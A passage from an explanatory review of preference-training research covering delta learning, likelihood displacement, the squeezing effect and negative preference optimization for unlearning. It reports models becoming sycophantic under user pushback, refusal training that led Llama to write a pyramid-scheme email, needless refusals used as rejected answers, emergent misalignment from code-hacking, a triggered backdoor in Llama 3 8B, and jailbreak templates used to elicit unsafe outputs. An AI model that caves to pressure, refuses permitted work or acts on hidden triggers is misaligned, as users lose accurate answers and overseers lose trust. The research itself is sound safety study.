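Developers often build pairs by collecting answers from several strong models and having another model grade them. For Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), GPT-4o graded answers to 271,000 prompts at a cost of about $10,000. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* whether the chosen answers need to be so good. They propose that a model can learn from the gap, or delta, between two answers even if it can already write a better answer than either.

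Their simplest test used the number of bold headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. By contrast, using DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the chosen answers, which supports the hypothesis. This also suggests how overcorrection can arise, since the pairs contained no information about how many headings were enough.

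Geng and colleagues then tried to replace Tülu 3's preference data. They started from the 8-billion-parameter version that Ai2 had fine-tuned on good answers but not yet trained on preferences. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, and a smaller model from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. Nobody graded the answers. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction following.

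| Preference data | Model writing chosen answers | Model writing rejected answers | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several strong models | Several models | 63.0 |

The best pair matched the original data, although its larger model was only about as good as Tülu. In the other two pairs, both models were weaker than Tülu on average, but not at everything. Even Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 41.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with Tülu's 31.2%, so some of the improvement on MATH may come from better examples. GSM8K is cleaner evidence because Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved only 66.2% of the problems, compared with Tülu's 76.0%, yet training Tülu with that model's answers as the chosen side raised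 its accuracy to 79.8%.

When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the chosen answers from a dataset written by weaker models, its average score fell from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on the full pairs of chosen and rejected answers instead raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5. In a comparison of Qwen models as sources of answers, imitation helped Tülu only when the source was stronger than Tülu. Training Tülu to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers helped more than training it to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's. Tülu had already learned from GPT-4o and human-written answers, so it may have had little to gain from more imitation.

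Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on all 21 pairs from a family of seven Qwen models to see how large the gap between chosen and rejected answers must be. GPT-4o graded the models' answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's scores rose with the gap in grades until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Two pairs left Tülu worse than before training. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as chosen and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model's as rejected. The log-likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers fell during this training. Geng and colleagues suspect that rejecting answers much better than Tülu's own taught it to avoid good behaviour.

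They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose accuracy depends on the angle between its weight vector and an ideal one. In a two-dimensional example, the ideal vector is (1, 0), so the second number measures error. The model in training is (0.8, 0.6), the better of two weak teachers is (0.6, 0.8), and the worse one is (0.28, 0.96). Adding the better teacher's vector to the model's gives (1.4, 1.4), which lowers the cosine similarity with the ideal from 0.80 to 0.71. Adding the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's, (0.32, −0.16), instead gives (1.12, 0.44) and raises the similarity to 0.93.

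The subtraction works here because the teachers share most of their error. If the worse teacher were (0.28, −0.96), adding the difference would lower the similarity to 0.43. The proof relies on vectors with many dimensions, where the teachers' errors rarely line up with those of the model in training. Real language models may not meet this condition, because they can differ in consistent ways unrelated to quality.

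### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Ai2 later used the method to train a released model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers built 200,000 pairs of answers for the reasoning version, with Qwen 3 32B's answers as the chosen ones and Qwen 3 0.6B's as the rejected ones. A development version with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Training it to imitate the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while training it on the pairs raised the average to 72.9.

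This supports the contrast with imitation but does not test learning from weaker models, because Qwen 3 32B averaged 83.2. The developers suggest that imitation failed because the imitated answers were worse than the data Olmo had already learned from. Preference training raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, from 58.8% to 66.3%, but lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 79.7 to 75.2.

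For the chat version, the developers added pairs graded by GPT-4.1. Their first attempt with newer models made Olmo worse than the older preference data did, apparently because nearly all the answers were good. They fixed this by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one. Larger models also wrote longer answers, so the pairs trained Olmo to be wordy. In the conversational data, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

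### Side effects of a fixed pair of models

Length is only one of the shortcuts that a fixed pair of models can introduce. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well an irrelevant feature predicts which answer is the chosen one. If the feature appears in a share p₊ of the chosen answers and p₋ of the rejected ones, the accuracy is:

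1/2 + |p₊ − p₋|/2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the chosen answer can be identified from bullet points alone 75% of the time. Generating more answers with the same two models does not change this. Using more models can, because a model with a distinctive style will sometimes write the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on its original preference data, which came from many models and an AI judge, and on data from several fixed pairs of models. The original data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. Data from more models, but without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained. By contrast, Geng and colleagues had found that a single Qwen pair slightly outperformed the original data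 for OLMo 2 7B. The two groups used different models and training settings, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

A fixed pair of models can also pass on harmful behavior. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they answered correctly, then had the user object. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training on only the answer pairs from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it to 0.6%.

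The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on data from different model pairs and found that the logarithm of each pair's ratio explained about 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Imitating Olmo's chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the comparison with rejected answers accounted for much of the effect.

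A developer could easily have missed the problem when reading the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 of those. None showed the model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an automated method had linked to sycophancy barely helped. A smaller model is therefore a risky source of rejected answers for alignment, since training can make any behavior, good or bad, more common if the smaller model shows it less often than the larger one.

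### Needless refusals as rejected answers

Safety data can contain a simple shortcut too. If every prompt is harmful, every chosen answer is a refusal and every rejected answer complies, preferring the refusal is always correct, so a model can learn to do that regardless of the request. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes data designed to prevent this. For harmful prompts, the rejected answers are unsafe, while for harmless prompts they are needless refusals and the chosen answers respond normally. If the two kinds of prompt were mixed evenly, always preferring the refusal would be correct only half the time.

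NVIDIA obtained the bad answers by prompting. Its developers elicited unsafe answers with jailbreak templates, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. They also sent harmful requests directly and kept the outputs that a safety classifier flagged. They elicited needless refusals by putting harmless requests into templates that told the model to refuse. Five open models generated candidates for both the good and the bad answers, and the developers picked one pair at random for each prompt. This variety should make it harder for the trained model to learn one model's style as a shortcut.

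The pairs train a reward model, which then scores the chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. The chat model never trains on the bad answers directly, so its behaviour depends on how well the reward model generalises from them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* does not compare training with and without the needless refusals, so the size of their benefit is unknown.

NVIDIA also tested DPO on the chat model itself, to stop it from calling tools that were not available. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 maths and science problems, and the developers labelled solutions with invented tool calls as rejected. After 50 training steps, the rate of such calls on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. NVIDIA left this step out of the released model's training because reinforcement learning had worked about as well.

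### Wrong solutions that look right

Wrong answers to maths problems are easy to collect, but many contain obvious mistakes that a capable model no longer makes. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, therefore trained a model to write convincing ones. Their method, Plausible Negative Samples (PNS), applies reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward that favours wrong answers:

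| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Badly formatted | −1 |
| Well formatted, correct answer | λ_c × reasoning score |
| Well formatted, wrong answer | 1 + λ_r × plausibility score + λ_c × reasoning score |

The format check combines fixed rules with an AI judge, so the model can't earn the reward for a wrong answer by omitting the answer or the working. The plausibility score comes from a separate reward model that Di and colleagues had trained to rate correct solutions above incorrect ones, so the bad model earns more for wrong solutions that this reward model rates highly. They round the score to coarse steps to make small fluctuations harder to exploit. For the reasoning score, an AI judge gives up to three points each for relevant steps, a conclusion that follows from them, following instructions and clean writing.

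The weights λ_r and λ_c set how much each of the two scores counts. If both weights were 0.5, a wrong solution with a plausibility score of 0.9 and a reasoning score of 0.8 would earn 1.85, while a correct solution with the same reasoning score would earn 0.4.

Di and colleagues used these solutions as rejected answers for three models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning on maths. The chosen answers were each model's own correct solutions. For comparison, they also ran DPO with ordinary wrong answers, collected by sampling solutions and keeping the incorrect ones. The table shows the models' average scores over five maths tests and two science tests.

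| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.28 | 29.01 | 19.70 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| RL, then DPO with PNS | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Di and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.03% over RL-trained models, but their table shows gains of only 0.24 to 0.55 points over RL alone. The 2.03 matches the 7-billion-parameter model's lead over a version they fine-tuned after RL to imitate wrong solutions. They also calculated the averages by dividing the sum of seven scores by eight, so the correct averages, and the gaps between them, are a seventh larger. Even with this correction, the gains over RL are small and uneven. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 85.7% to 90.4% on ARC but fell from 39.9% to 36.4% on GPQA.

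The plausible solutions have a clearer advantage over ordinary wrong answers, because they did not cause the damage that ordinary wrong answers did. Ordinary wrong answers lowered the average for all three models, and the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA fell from 32.3% to 21.2%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

Di and colleagues also removed parts of the reward and applied DPO to the 7-billion-parameter model without earlier RL. With the full reward, its average on the maths tests rose from 33.28 to 34.53. Without the plausibility score, it fell to 32.32. It fell to 26.99 without the requirement that answers be wrong, because DPO could then penalise correct solutions.

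The ordinary wrong answers mostly contained faulty logic, while the plausible ones more often applied a false fact or the wrong theorem in a coherent argument. This fits Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near misses make the best negative examples.

### A model's own misbehaviour as the rejected side

A separate bad model may be unnecessary if the model in training produces bad answers itself. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a code-hacking task of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. During training, a frozen copy of the original model checked the answers against a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. An answer that failed became the rejected side of a pair, with an ethical alternative as the chosen side. The total loss was:

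L = L_task + 0.1 × L_DPO

The small weight on the DPO loss kept it from interfering with the coding task, and accuracy was almost the same with and without it. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded answers to 24 unrelated questions for alignment. The average score over five runs was 91 with the method and 85 without it. Four other methods scored between 86 and 90, including inoculation prompting (88), which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted.

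Kolář reports that training on good answers alone did not work, but gives no figures. Kolář suggests this may be because misaligned behaviour occupies a small region of the space of possible weights, which training can easily avoid once the model has detected it.

The six-point difference is hard to interpret. The grader sometimes gave 85 or 90 to harmless answers that it merely disagreed with, so a score of 85 does not necessarily indicate misalignment. The main experiment also used only one small model.

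Another test used a version of Llama 3 8B with a backdoor that made it misbehave only after a trigger. The self-check found no problems while the backdoor was dormant, but the method detected and corrected the bad behaviour once the trigger had activated it. A model's own answers can serve as negatives only if the bad behaviour appears during training and the checker detects it.

### Correcting bad examples instead

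Bad answers can also be useful as drafts for good ones. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. This made 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Epifano then repeated the training after either deleting some of the bad answers or having another model correct them.

| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
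|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers helped more than deleting half of them. Correcting that quarter also improved the model's medical advice by 12.9 points out of 100 compared with deleting it. Rewording some of the bad answers while keeping their errors had no clear benefit, so the correct content probably mattered more than the new wording.

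Correct answers to different questions also reduced misalignment. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, misalignment fell to 23.1%. In another experiment, Epifano briefly trained the already misaligned model on corrected answers, which reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%, and training on the same amount of ordinary chat reduced it to 14.9%.

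The model is trained to imitate these corrections, with no penalty on the bad originals, so reducing emergent misalignment does not always require negative examples. This is hard to reconcile with Kolář's results, where using good answers alone failed. One possible reason is that Kolář kept training on all the harmful examples, while Epifano replaced some of them or stopped using them. Each of Epifano's results comes from only three training runs, which changed a tiny adapter in a single layer, and it is unknown whether the repair survives further training.

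Epifano did not try using each correction as the chosen answer and the bad original as the rejected one. In a related experiment that Epifano cites, Xiao and Aranguri swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the OLMo 2 preference pairs most responsible for a harmful behaviour. Swapping the labels reduced the behaviour more than deleting the pairs did, but only when they changed the largest number of pairs.

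## Why penalising one answer can raise a worse one

Preference training can lower the probability of the chosen answer, an effect called likelihood displacement. It does the most harm when the lost probability goes to an answer worse than both answers in the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and showed that it can undo a model's safety training.

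### A loss that depends only on the gap

Suppose DPO lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer from −10 to −12 and that of the rejected answer from −11 to −20. The gap between them grows from 1 to 8, so the loss falls, but the chosen answer is now only about a seventh as likely as before (e⁻² ≈ 0.14).

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, such as the chosen one in slightly different words. Razin and colleagues call this benign and suspect it is common, since DPO usually improves models. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to a much worse answer.

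Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, large numbers of examples or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues therefore trained models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. The chosen answer still lost probability, even in models that had not been fine-tuned first.

The most striking case was OLMo-1B, a small open model trained to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and this was among the three largest increases in all eight stable runs. By step 25, most of the probability had shifted to lowercase "no", which is harmless, so the damage depended on when training stopped. Results for other models were less consistent. In five runs training Llama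 3 8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probabilities of "No" and "Never" each rose noticeably only once.

### How "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

This happens because of how a model computes its logits. The model represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) called a hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of the same length. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. To raise the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

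Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, one for denial and one for emphasis. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, 3) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −2), because the two words express the same amount of denial. Moving the hidden embedding by (0, −2) lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 6, and leaves that of "Yes" unchanged. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 4, which lowers the loss, but the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" also rises by a factor of 7.4.

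Training also adjusts the token vectors, which directly pushes up the probability of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the actual "No" and "Never" vectors had a component of 0.16 along the "No" vector and 3.14 at right angles to it. The update was therefore mostly in a direction unrelated to "No". OLMo-1B had a less extreme split, 1.62 and 2.26, but its "No" lost far more probability, so this measure alone does not predict how severe the displacement will be.

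### The CHES score

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which estimates how much displacement a pair will cause:

CHES = (Σ h₊) · (Σ h₋) − ‖Σ h₊‖²

Here h₊ and h₋ are the hidden embeddings at each position in the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer's embeddings sum to (3, 1) and the rejected answer's sum to (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If the rejected answer's embeddings sum to (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Computing the score requires running the model only once on each pair, without any training.

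To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, by score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Without exception, the chosen answers lost more probability as the score rose, and in the lowest-scoring sets they became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so similar wording was not the problem. However, a long rejected answer raises the score, because nearly all the products of hidden embeddings are positive in current models.

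This seems to conflict with the evidence that near misses make the best negative examples. A near miss can still teach a useful distinction even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, which partly explains the discrepancy. In maths, the lost probability may go to another correct solution. Hamdan and Yuret also used their near misses only to rank a fixed list of options, so the probability of anything outside the list didn't matter.

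### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

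DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. When asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama produced two refusals that differed by a few words. It was then trained to prefer one over the other, and after training it wrote the email. Razin and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained separately on pairs of harmful answers.

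They compared three remedies. The first added an imitation loss, the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The third replaced the data with answers that various other models had written and people had labelled. The table shows how the log-probability of the chosen answers changed.

| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
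|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with imitation loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on low-CHES pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with imitation loss |
| DPO on human-labelled answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering gave higher refusal rates than the imitation loss, although the chosen answers still lost much of their probability, presumably mostly to other refusals. A developer who only checks whether the chosen answers are becoming less likely would therefore wrongly rank the imitation loss above filtering.

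Filtering discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, so a developer who already has refusal labels could probably find many of them without computing CHES scores. The imitation loss keeps all the data but adds a weight to tune, and the best value was 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps with ordinary instructions.

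### The squeezing effect

The models in the refusal experiment wrote their own rejected answers. Using answers from a separate bad model carries a further risk. Penalising an answer that is already unlikely moves probability from nearly all other outputs to the one that is currently most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

The effect follows from the gradient-ascent formula. A step of size 1 lowers the penalised token's logit by 1 − p, where p is its probability, and raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability. The table shows one such step for four tokens, first when the least likely is penalised and then when the most likely is.

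| Token | Before | D penalised | A penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.582 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.360 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Penalising D lowers D's probability by less than 0.01, but it lowers B's by 0.07 and C's by almost half. All of the lost probability goes to A. Penalising A instead makes every other token more likely.

A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it gives high probability, as in the last column. A different model's answers contain more tokens like D. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, also traces squeezing to "easy negatives", which DPO keeps pushing down even though the model already gives them low probability. The unlikelihood loss largely avoids the problem because its push on D would be about a hundred times weaker.

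*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends Ren and Sutherland's work, explains why squeezing happens in DPO even though DPO also raises a chosen answer. Where both answers follow the same text, the push towards the chosen token lowers the other logits by exactly as much as the penalty raises them. The cancellation is complete only in that case. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", their contexts differ after the first word, and the squeezing adds up over the rest of the answer and over many pairs.

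Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the chosen answers, rewordings of them and unrelated sentences. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the token that the model ranked first at each position in the chosen answers. The log-likelihood of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

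The top tokens may not form a sensible answer, and a model that concentrates on them can get stuck in loops. One chatbot in the thesis ended a reply by thanking the user over and over. But eight passes is a lot of training, and Razin and colleagues made only one in their refusal experiment.

Using another model's answers does not always cause harm. The human-labelled answers in the refusal experiment came from other models, and training still made the chosen ones more likely. Those pairs contrasted refusing and complying more clearly, and Razin and colleagues used a lower learning rate for them. The evidence therefore supports treating a separate bad model as a risk to check for, especially when its answers look nothing like those of the model in training.

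### Tracing the effect of penalties during training

Squeezing describes a single update, and its effect over a whole training run is harder to measure because rewards and penalties act together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated them with a method called endpoint probing. They trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to held-out prompts, which they call endpoints. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether a training step would have moved the model towards those answers:

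score = ∇L_end · ∇L

L is the training loss, and L_end is the loss on the final answers. A positive score means lowering L also lowers L_end. Gradients add, so the score is the sum of a part for the chosen answers and a part for the rejected ones. If these are +3 and −1, the score for the whole step is +2. In a check on two models, the scores matched the actual effect of single training steps almost perfectly.

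The role of penalties varied with the training method. In negative preference optimization (NPO), which uses only rejected answers, the penalties moved the model towards its final answers throughout training, though less directly over time. So penalties alone can lead a model in a consistent direction.

In DPO, the result depended on the prompts. On prompts from the training dataset, the chosen answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the penalties had no clear direction. On similar prompts from another dataset, the chosen answers at first moved the model towards its final answers while the penalties moved it away. Later, the penalties moved it towards them and the chosen answers moved it away. In each phase, removing the part that moved the model away still lowered its win rate.

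The reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO showed no such switch. Their penalties pushed against the final answers at every stage, which may help the model keep trying alternatives.

Wang and colleagues also ran DPO on fresh answers from the model itself. The switch happened there too, so the source of the answers does not by itself determine what the penalties do. Endpoint probing measures movement towards the answers the model ended up giving, whether or not those are good, so it cannot show whether squeezing harms a model.

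### Other remedies and their costs

The most direct response to squeezing is to take the rejected answers from the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland cite experiments in which this works better than using a fixed dataset. However, it requires a grader to rate new answers throughout training, whereas one of DPO's main attractions was that it avoided a separate reward model. The advantage is also not guaranteed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B beat its fine-tuned starting point in 62% of comparisons after DPO on its own answers and 72% after DPO on fixed data. The two runs used very different learning rates, so this is not a fair test of the data source.

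Ren and Sutherland propose a method that takes less compute: fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when the penalties begin. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned in the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% when ChatGPT was the judge and 60% when Claude 3 was. The drawback is that the model first learns to imitate bad answers. According to the thesis, this is generally safe when the rejected answers are only slightly worse than the chosen ones, but inadvisable when they contain harmful material, as the answers from a deliberately bad model do.

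Wang and colleagues change the balance between the two halves of the DPO loss during training:

L = 2(1 − λ) L₊ + 2λ L₋

L₊ makes the chosen answers more likely and L₋ makes the rejected ones less likely. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1, so training starts with imitation and ends with penalties. Across several schedules, win rates for Qwen3-1.7B were 84% to 88%, compared with 72% for ordinary DPO. For Llama 3 8B they were 70% to 78%, compared with 67%. Developers have to choose when the shift begins and ends, and the best times differed between models. Wang and colleagues did not correct the win rates for answer length, so longer answers may explain some of the gain. The result is also surprising given the squeezing effect, because this schedule penalises rejected answers most heavily once they have become unlikely.

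*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead. Its analysis finds that penalties push the model fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply, and that an optimiser designed to avoid sharp curvature reduces squeezing. Standard optimisers of this kind compute a second gradient at every step.

Another option is to penalise good rejected answers less. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example where the chosen answer has a reward score of 0.95 and the rejected one 0.91. Ordinary DPO does not account for how close the scores are, and after training on such pairs the model's answers became long-winded and scored poorly. Lan's method, MaPPO, uses the scores to adjust the weight of the rejected answer. It improved results on three chat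 benchmarks across several model families, but it needs a reward score for every answer.

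## Negative preference optimization: training on bad examples alone

DPO trains on pairs of good and bad answers, but developers sometimes have only the bad ones. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains on bad answers alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Negative Preference Optimization* by removing the good answer from DPO's loss. They designed it to make a model forget part of its training data, but the same loss can penalise harmful answers.

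### Why gradient ascent collapses

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a model that has already trained on them. Laws such as the EU's data protection regulation may give a person the right to have personal data deleted. A developer may also want to remove a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers call the unwanted examples the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set would be ideal but is too expensive for large models. Practical methods instead fine-tune the existing model, with the aim of making it behave like the retrained one.

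The simplest of these methods is gradient ascent on the forget set. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, the model at first became more like one retrained without that data. Soon afterwards its general ability fell to zero and it wrote gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse. It also stopped resembling the retrained model, which would still write normally.

Gradient ascent makes its largest updates on improbable tokens, so examples that the model has already forgotten keep changing its weights. Adding an ordinary training loss on the retain set did not prevent the collapse.

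### Dropping the chosen answer from DPO

Let r be the current probability of a bad answer divided by its probability under the reference model, which here is the model before unlearning. If r is 0.01, the answer has become a hundred times less likely. Without the chosen answer, the DPO loss for one example is:

−log σ(−β log r) = log(1 + rᵝ)

Zhang and colleagues multiply this by 2/β to get the NPO loss:

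L = (2/β) log(1 + rᵝ)

The loss falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely and, unlike the gradient-ascent loss, can go no lower.

The gradient shows how this changes training. Write u for log r, so that rᵝ = e^(βu). Then:

dL/du = (2/β) × βrᵝ / (1 + rᵝ) = 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

The reference probability never changes, so u rises and falls with the log-probability of the answer. Gradient ascent lowers that log-probability with a constant weight of 1. NPO multiplies the same step for each example by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

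| r | NPO weight, β = 1 | NPO weight, β = 0.1 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 1 |

The smaller β is, the longer NPO keeps lowering the probability of a bad example. As β approaches 0, rᵝ approaches 1 for any r, so the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Likewise, the loss for small β is approximately (2/β) log 2 + log r, where only log r depends on the model's parameters.

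A β as small as 0.1 can prevent a collapse because r is a ratio of the probabilities of whole answers. If training halves the probability of every token in a 50-token answer, r falls to about 10⁻¹⁵, and the weight at β = 0.1 is only 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for logistic regression with forget examples that barely overlap, NPO moves away from the original model much more slowly than gradient ascent does. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the distance by about 100 under gradient ascent, while log(t + 1), where t is the number of steps, only roughly doubles. The NPO model never stops moving, so it may still collapse, but more slowly.

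The weight also doesn't account for how likely the model was to give an answer before training. Every example starts at r = 1, even an answer that the model would almost never give, so NPO begins at the full strength of gradient ascent. When the bad examples come from a very different model, NPO should therefore be susceptible to the squeezing effect, at least early in training.

### Forgetting fictitious authors

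The main early test of NPO was *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for which GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Developers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, and retraining without a few of them takes little enough compute that the retrained model can serve as an exact standard of comparison.

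Forget quality, one of the two measures TOFU uses to score a method, starts from a "truth ratio" for each question about a forgotten author. This is the average length-adjusted probability of several false answers divided by that of a reworded correct answer. If the false answers average 0.1 and the correct one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model evidently still retains the fact. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's, so a value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between them. The measure also catches excessive forgetting, where a model has learned to avoid the true answer and makes it far less likely than the false ones, which the retrained model wouldn't do.

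Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so it is close to zero if any one score is.

Maini and colleagues tried several methods, including gradient ascent, and none made the model forget the authors effectively. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with NPO on Llama 2 7B, counting a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, several methods passed. Gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, every method other than NPO failed, and only NPO combined with a loss on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's utility.

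Some of this pattern may come from the test, because two authors supply only 40 questions, which makes it hard to detect a difference between two models. A forget quality above 0.05 means that the test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that the models are the same.

Zhang and colleagues then raised the share of forgotten authors. NPO with the retain loss was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001, which was much better than the other methods' scores but too low to pass by their standard. NPO passed at 50% when they gave the retain loss five times the weight of the NPO loss, with utility above 0.55. With a weight of 12, it passed even at 90%. For these larger tasks, they measured forgetting only on the 20 authors from the 10% task, so they did not check most of the forgotten authors.

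These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one 2023 model, which was trained to forget facts it had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining may be much harder to isolate.

### What the retained data contributes

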